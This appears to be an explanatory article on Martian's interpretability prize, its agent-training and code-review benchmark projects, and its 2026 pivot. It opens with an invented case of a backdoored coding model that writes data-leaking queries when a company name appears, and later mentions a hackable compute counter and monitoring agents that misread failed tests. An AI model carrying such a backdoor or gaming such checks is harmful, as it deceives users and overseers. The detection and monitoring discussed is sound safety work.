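This case and its figures are invented. A team plants a backdoor in a coding model. The model normally writes safe database queries, but when a file mentions a certain company, it writes queries that let an attacker read private data. A second team knows nothing about the trigger and tries to find the fault by studying the model's internals.

The obvious baseline is to give the model many ordinary prompts and scan the code it writes. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, the chance that 5,000 random prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. With 30,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 5%. To beat this baseline, the second team's method has to take less compute than running the extra prompts, or find triggers too rare to turn up by chance.

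Suppose the team finds a component that becomes active whenever the company's name appears. The component might simply represent the name. To show that it causes the fault, the team has to switch it off and get safe queries, then switch it on without the name and get unsafe ones. Doing the same to similar components should have neither effect.

The team then compares its repair with a simple alternative, further training on examples of safe code. It developed both repairs using only Python.

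| Test | Original model | Component switched off | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe queries in Python, with trigger | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Unsafe queries in Java, with trigger | 88% | 7% | 40% |
| Ordinary programming tasks passed | 80% | 79% | 74% |

The two repairs look equally good in Python, but the Java test shows that further training fixed much less of the underlying fault than the interpretability method did. Further training also made the model worse at ordinary work. Even so, the interpretability method would fail Martian's standard for this job if a cheap security scanner caught every unsafe query, however accurate the method's explanation was. The team would also have to say how much of the model it had searched, because there could be a second trigger.

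Researchers have already run a contest of this type on image models. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a competition, completed in March 2024, for methods that help people recognise planted faults. Using the organisers' best method, 100 people had answered 49% of the eight-option questions correctly, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Four entries succeeded, and one set a new record.

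### Terms and judging

Martian's $1 million covers grants for proposed research and awards for finished work. Martian judges the entries itself by how much progress each could make on the four problems. Work outside code generation is eligible, and the four kinds of research are only suggestions.

Martian does not appear to have published a deadline, how it divides the money between grants and awards, how large each payment is, who the judges are, or who owns the results. One opportunities board lists a deadline of 1 February 2026, but the listing's text is machine-generated and the board asks readers to report mistakes, so the date is uncertain.

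The lack of an ownership rule matters because Martian is working on the same problems and sells software that it expects interpretability to improve. Before accepting a grant, a university researcher would want to know whether the company could use the resulting code in its products or delay publication.

Entrants to the MIT contest knew that they had to beat 49% and that the bounty was $4,000. But contestants can game a fixed target. In June 2026 ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, announced a contest that uses software to count the computation in each entry. It warned that the counter was "definitely hackable", for example by changing numbers held in memory, and told contestants not to exploit this. Martian's judges can reject a trick that the rules don't cover, but an entrant can't tell in advance how they would weigh a theorem against a debugging tool.

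## How researchers responded, and what Martian became in 2026

Martian thanked nine researchers for reviewing the prize's call for proposals: Yonatan Belinkov, Stephen Casper, Leo Gao, Mor Geva, John Hewitt, Ana Marasović, Neel Nanda, Hadas Orgad and Jeff Phillips. It did not describe them as judges. The review gave people who knew the field well a chance to catch mistakes, but commenting on a draft is common among researchers and doesn't imply agreement with it. Martian's post doesn't include their comments, so readers can't tell whether any of them objected or whether Martian changed the text in response.

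Two of the nine, Nanda of Google DeepMind and Gao of OpenAI, took opposite sides on the future of the field around when Martian launched the prize.

### The argument at NeurIPS

Martian launched the prize at NeurIPS in December 2025, according to NBC News' *At AI's biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery*. The conference, the largest in AI research, drew a record 26,000 people to San Diego. Upadhyay compared interpretability to physics at a stage when physicists are still asking whether electrons exist and are far from measuring them to another decimal place.

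Google DeepMind's interpretability team had just announced that it was giving up on understanding every part of a model. Nanda wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years. In its own post, the team said it was disappointed by progress on this ambitious approach, including its own. It also said that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, agents and long chains of reasoning. The team proposes choosing a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then a task with measurable results that stands in for that goal. If the results don't improve, researchers find out early that a promising idea isn't working.

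By contrast, Gao announced at the end of the same week that he was doubling down on the attempt "to fully understand how neural networks work."

The two sides differ partly over whether a large network has an explanation short enough for a person to follow. Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told NBC News that he suspected it doesn't, though he expected useful partial explanations. If he is right, full reverse-engineering will fail no matter how long researchers work on it. But if such an explanation does exist, a team that works only on measurable tasks could spend years improving tools for current models and miss a theory that would also cover later ones.

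Martian's prize requires practical tools to beat simple alternatives, which is close to Google's position, but it also calls for complete explanations and new mathematical foundations, which is closer to Gao's. That may be why both men were willing to comment on the draft.

The argument continued in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire said that most neurons in a language model are readable. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view, that most single neurons mix unrelated meanings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he changed his mind after an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and that Nanda thinks he uses the word "readable" too loosely. If Cammarata is right, Martian had good reason to doubt that superposition was the main obstacle, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine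 to produce an answer.

The prize seems to have drawn little public reaction. NBC News gave it one sentence, and none of the other researchers NBC quoted mentioned the prize.

### What happened to the $1 million?

Martian does not appear to have announced a winner or a grant from the prize by December 2026. Plushcap lists the company's blog posts up to June 2026, and none of the titles announces an award.

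The nearest is a very short post called "AI Safety Grant Update: Purging Corrupted Capabilities across Language Models". Its title doesn't mention the prize, and the post may well be older than the prize. Plushcap dates it to 13 June 2026, but it gives the same date for Martian's Accenture announcement, which came out in September 2024, so that is probably the date Plushcap collected the posts.

None of this shows that Martian paid nothing. It could have told grant recipients privately, and a researcher might first mention the money in a paper's acknowledgements a year later. Silence about an award for finished work would be stranger, since such awards are given largely for publicity. Martian may also still have been considering entries.

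In January 2026, Martian's home page had a banner inviting people to apply for the prize, and a blog post that month also mentioned it. By May, the text of the home page did not mention the prize.

### Studying agents over long tasks

In the January post, Martian argued that interpretability should move from single answers to AI agents working through long tasks. According to Plushcap, the company wanted researchers to compare what an agent represents internally with the actual state of the world, then use the comparison to control the agent as well as explain it. Martian's example was an agent that repairs software.

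Such an agent might edit a file, run the tests and misread a failure as a success. Every later step may be sensible given that mistake, so studying the final answer won't reveal much. If a linear probe could detect that the model internally represents the tests as having passed, a monitor could compare this with the real test result and stop the agent early. The probe would be worth having only if it caught errors missed by a simpler monitor that just reads the test result and the agent's next message.

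Other researchers were making a similar case. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* describes a growing consensus that the field must study more realistic settings, and says that existing work on agents has used only toy or static environments. Google DeepMind said it changed course partly because current methods work poorly on agents. Martian had picked a real gap, but it had few results to build on.

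### ARES

Later in January, Martian released ARES, free software for training coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. A coding agent usually consists of an LLM plus ordinary software that builds the prompts, edits files and runs commands. Martian's *ARES* explains that the system trains the LLM inside the agent instead of treating the whole agent as a black box.

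The agent's software sends the LLM a prompt, which ARES treats as an observation. ARES treats the LLM's response as an action. The software carries out the action, perhaps by changing a line of code, and sends a new prompt describing what happened. At the end, tests can check the repair and supply the reward.

ARES does this "online", meaning the model learns from fresh attempts as training goes on. Martian objects that training in batches leaves the model less room to explore and discover new behaviour, according to Plushcap's *ARES*. The software comes with tens of thousands of coding tasks whose solutions a computer can check, and it can run hundreds or thousands of these tasks in parallel.

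The only published result seems to concern speed. Daytona, which supplies the isolated computers where the agents run their code, reports that its service cut Martian's evaluation times from hours to minutes. Daytona has a commercial interest in that figure, and faster evaluation doesn't show that agents trained with ARES are better or easier to understand.

Martian also presents ARES as a tool for mechanistic interpretability because it gives researchers raw access to the LLM's requests and responses. These only show the model's behaviour, so a researcher who wants its internal activity must run an open model and record that activity separately. ARES could still help by producing many long, realistic runs, which researchers would need to test the ideas in the January post.

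### Code Review Bench

Code Review Bench drew the most visible outside response of Martian's research projects in 2026. It tests AI tools that read a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, and comment on its faults. It does not study models' internals. Eisenkot (2026), in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*, dates its launch to 26 February, while Sood (2026), of the competing company CodeAnt AI, puts it in March.

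The benchmark has two parts. The offline test uses 50 pull requests and 173 reference comments describing known problems, according to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*. The benchmark's published code, *code review benchmark*, downloads each tool's reviews, splits them into separate issues, merges duplicates and has an LLM judge them. The online part tracks how developers behave in real projects, presumably including whether they act on a tool's comments. Sood reports that by March it covered 17 tools and more than 200,000 pull requests.

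Martian combined offline and online evaluation because of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. According to Plushcap's *Code Review Bench*, Martian thought this had happened to SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and hoped that disagreements between the offline and online results would reveal the same problem in its own benchmark. ARES includes a version of SWE-bench among its training tasks, which is reasonable because tasks can remain useful for training long after they stop being a good test.

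Several vendors advertised their results. CodeRabbit reported the highest overall score, 51.2%, and the highest recall. Baz claimed first place in precision, while Qodo said it ranked second overall. These claims can all be true, because the scores reward different things. Precision (P) is the share of a tool's comments that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the known problems that it finds. CodeRabbit's overall score is F1, which weights them equally. Baz's post also shows F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

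F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

With invented figures for two tools, the choice of score reverses the ranking:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 30% | 43.6% | 60.0% |
| Thorough | 45% | 60% | 51.4% | 47.4% |

A team that ignores noisy reviewers would prefer the cautious tool, while a bank checking its payment system might accept false alarms to get the thorough one.

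Small differences in the offline test mean little. If a tool finds half of 173 independent problems, the margin of error from chance alone is about seven percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because problems in the same pull request tend to resemble each other. A tool's precision score may also drop when it finds a real fault missing from the reference list.

The online part has far more data, but what that data means may be changing. Martian's analysis of more than 500,000 pull requests found that people engage substantially with the AI's review in some, while in others the work is mostly automated and people hardly take part, according to Plushcap's *Code Review Bench*. A coding agent's acceptance of a reviewing tool's comment is weaker evidence of the comment's value than a programmer's acceptance, because the agent may accept nearly everything.

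Even so, the benchmark filled a need. Sood points out that vendors had produced most earlier comparisons, and each had found its own product to be the best. Martian doesn't appear to sell a code-review tool, so it has less reason to favour one. It did work closely with Qodo to rerun the test on a newer version of Qodo's product. The rerun makes the result more current, but it is fair to competitors only if they can get the same treatment.

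### From router seller to research lab

In January 2026, Martian's home page had a banner for the prize at the top, and the rest of the page advertised its products. Martian called the router "our flagship tool" and also promoted the gateway, Airlock and an LLM judge. A chart showed scores of 75% for the router, 55% for Claude Sonnet and 35% for the smaller Claude Haiku, but Martian didn't name the test in the surrounding text.

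The page explained the router with an example of two students. Anna gets 70% of the questions right and Ben gets 30%, so giving each question to the right student could produce a perfect score. That requires Ben to know exactly the answers Anna doesn't. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 79% of questions (1 − 0.3 × 0.7), and the mistakes that LLMs share would lower that figure further.

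By May, Martian had replaced the sales pitch on its home page with an introduction to "a team of researchers who've left the big labs", and the page named no product. The company divided its work into measurement, explanation and application. Measurement includes Code Review Bench, and explanation covers long tasks, the mathematics of what models learn and the geometry of their internal features. Martian also explained its name there, comparing models to alien minds that have landed on Earth and citing "the Martians", a nickname for the brilliant Hungarian émigré scientists of the twentieth century, including John von Neumann.

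Martian had also recruited Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, as an advisory principal scientist, according to Plushcap's *Hiring Announcement*. Barez kept his university post.

The change was mostly in emphasis, since the January page already had a section on the research lab and the May page still promised products. Martian also kept the gateway. LLM Reference's *Martian*, a directory entry last checked on 29 October 2026, still lists it, though without a public pricing page. The entry classes the gateway's prices as "passthrough", which normally means customers pay what the model's provider charges. If Martian adds no markup, the gateway can't earn much from ordinary requests.

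The gateway's documentation still describes some routing. According to Martian's *Available Models*, a programmer can add ":cheap" to a model's name, and the gateway then sends the request to the most cost-effective model that meets the named model's standard. Martian promised more for its original router, which was supposed to beat every individual model. Martian doesn't explain on the page how it decides that two models are comparable in quality.

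### The routing market in 2026

Martian stopped presenting its router as its main product just as routing became fashionable. Companies were trying to cut what their engineers spent on AI, and one head of engineering told Gergely in *The Pulse* that they wished for an "intelligent" router that would pick the right model for each task. Butcher reports that Nvidia was promoting routing as a key part of the software for AI agents. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) called the trend an obsession in Silicon Valley, and Capelouto (2026) described a growing number of routing firms in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*.

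Demand for routing didn't guarantee a good business, though. Semafor's *Startup Sapiom routes clients’ AI to lowest-cost tokens* suggested that routing might already be a commodity, because Amazon and Microsoft included it in their cloud services and open-source routers were free. Amazon's version chooses between two models of the same family, according to LLM Reference, while Microsoft's lets customers favour cost, quality or a balance of the two. Both companies can offer routing to their existing cloud customers.

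Size was another problem for small firms. TrustedRouter told Axios that it had processed more than a billion tokens in one day. According to Semafor, OpenRouter was handling 25 trillion a week, or about 3,600 times as many per day. OpenRouter also offered its customers its own automatic router.

These conditions gave Martian a plausible commercial reason to change direction, although the founders don't appear to have cited them. They also weaken the original plan, in which income from routing would pay for interpretability. Martian still says products will fund its research, but it has not said which product will replace the router.
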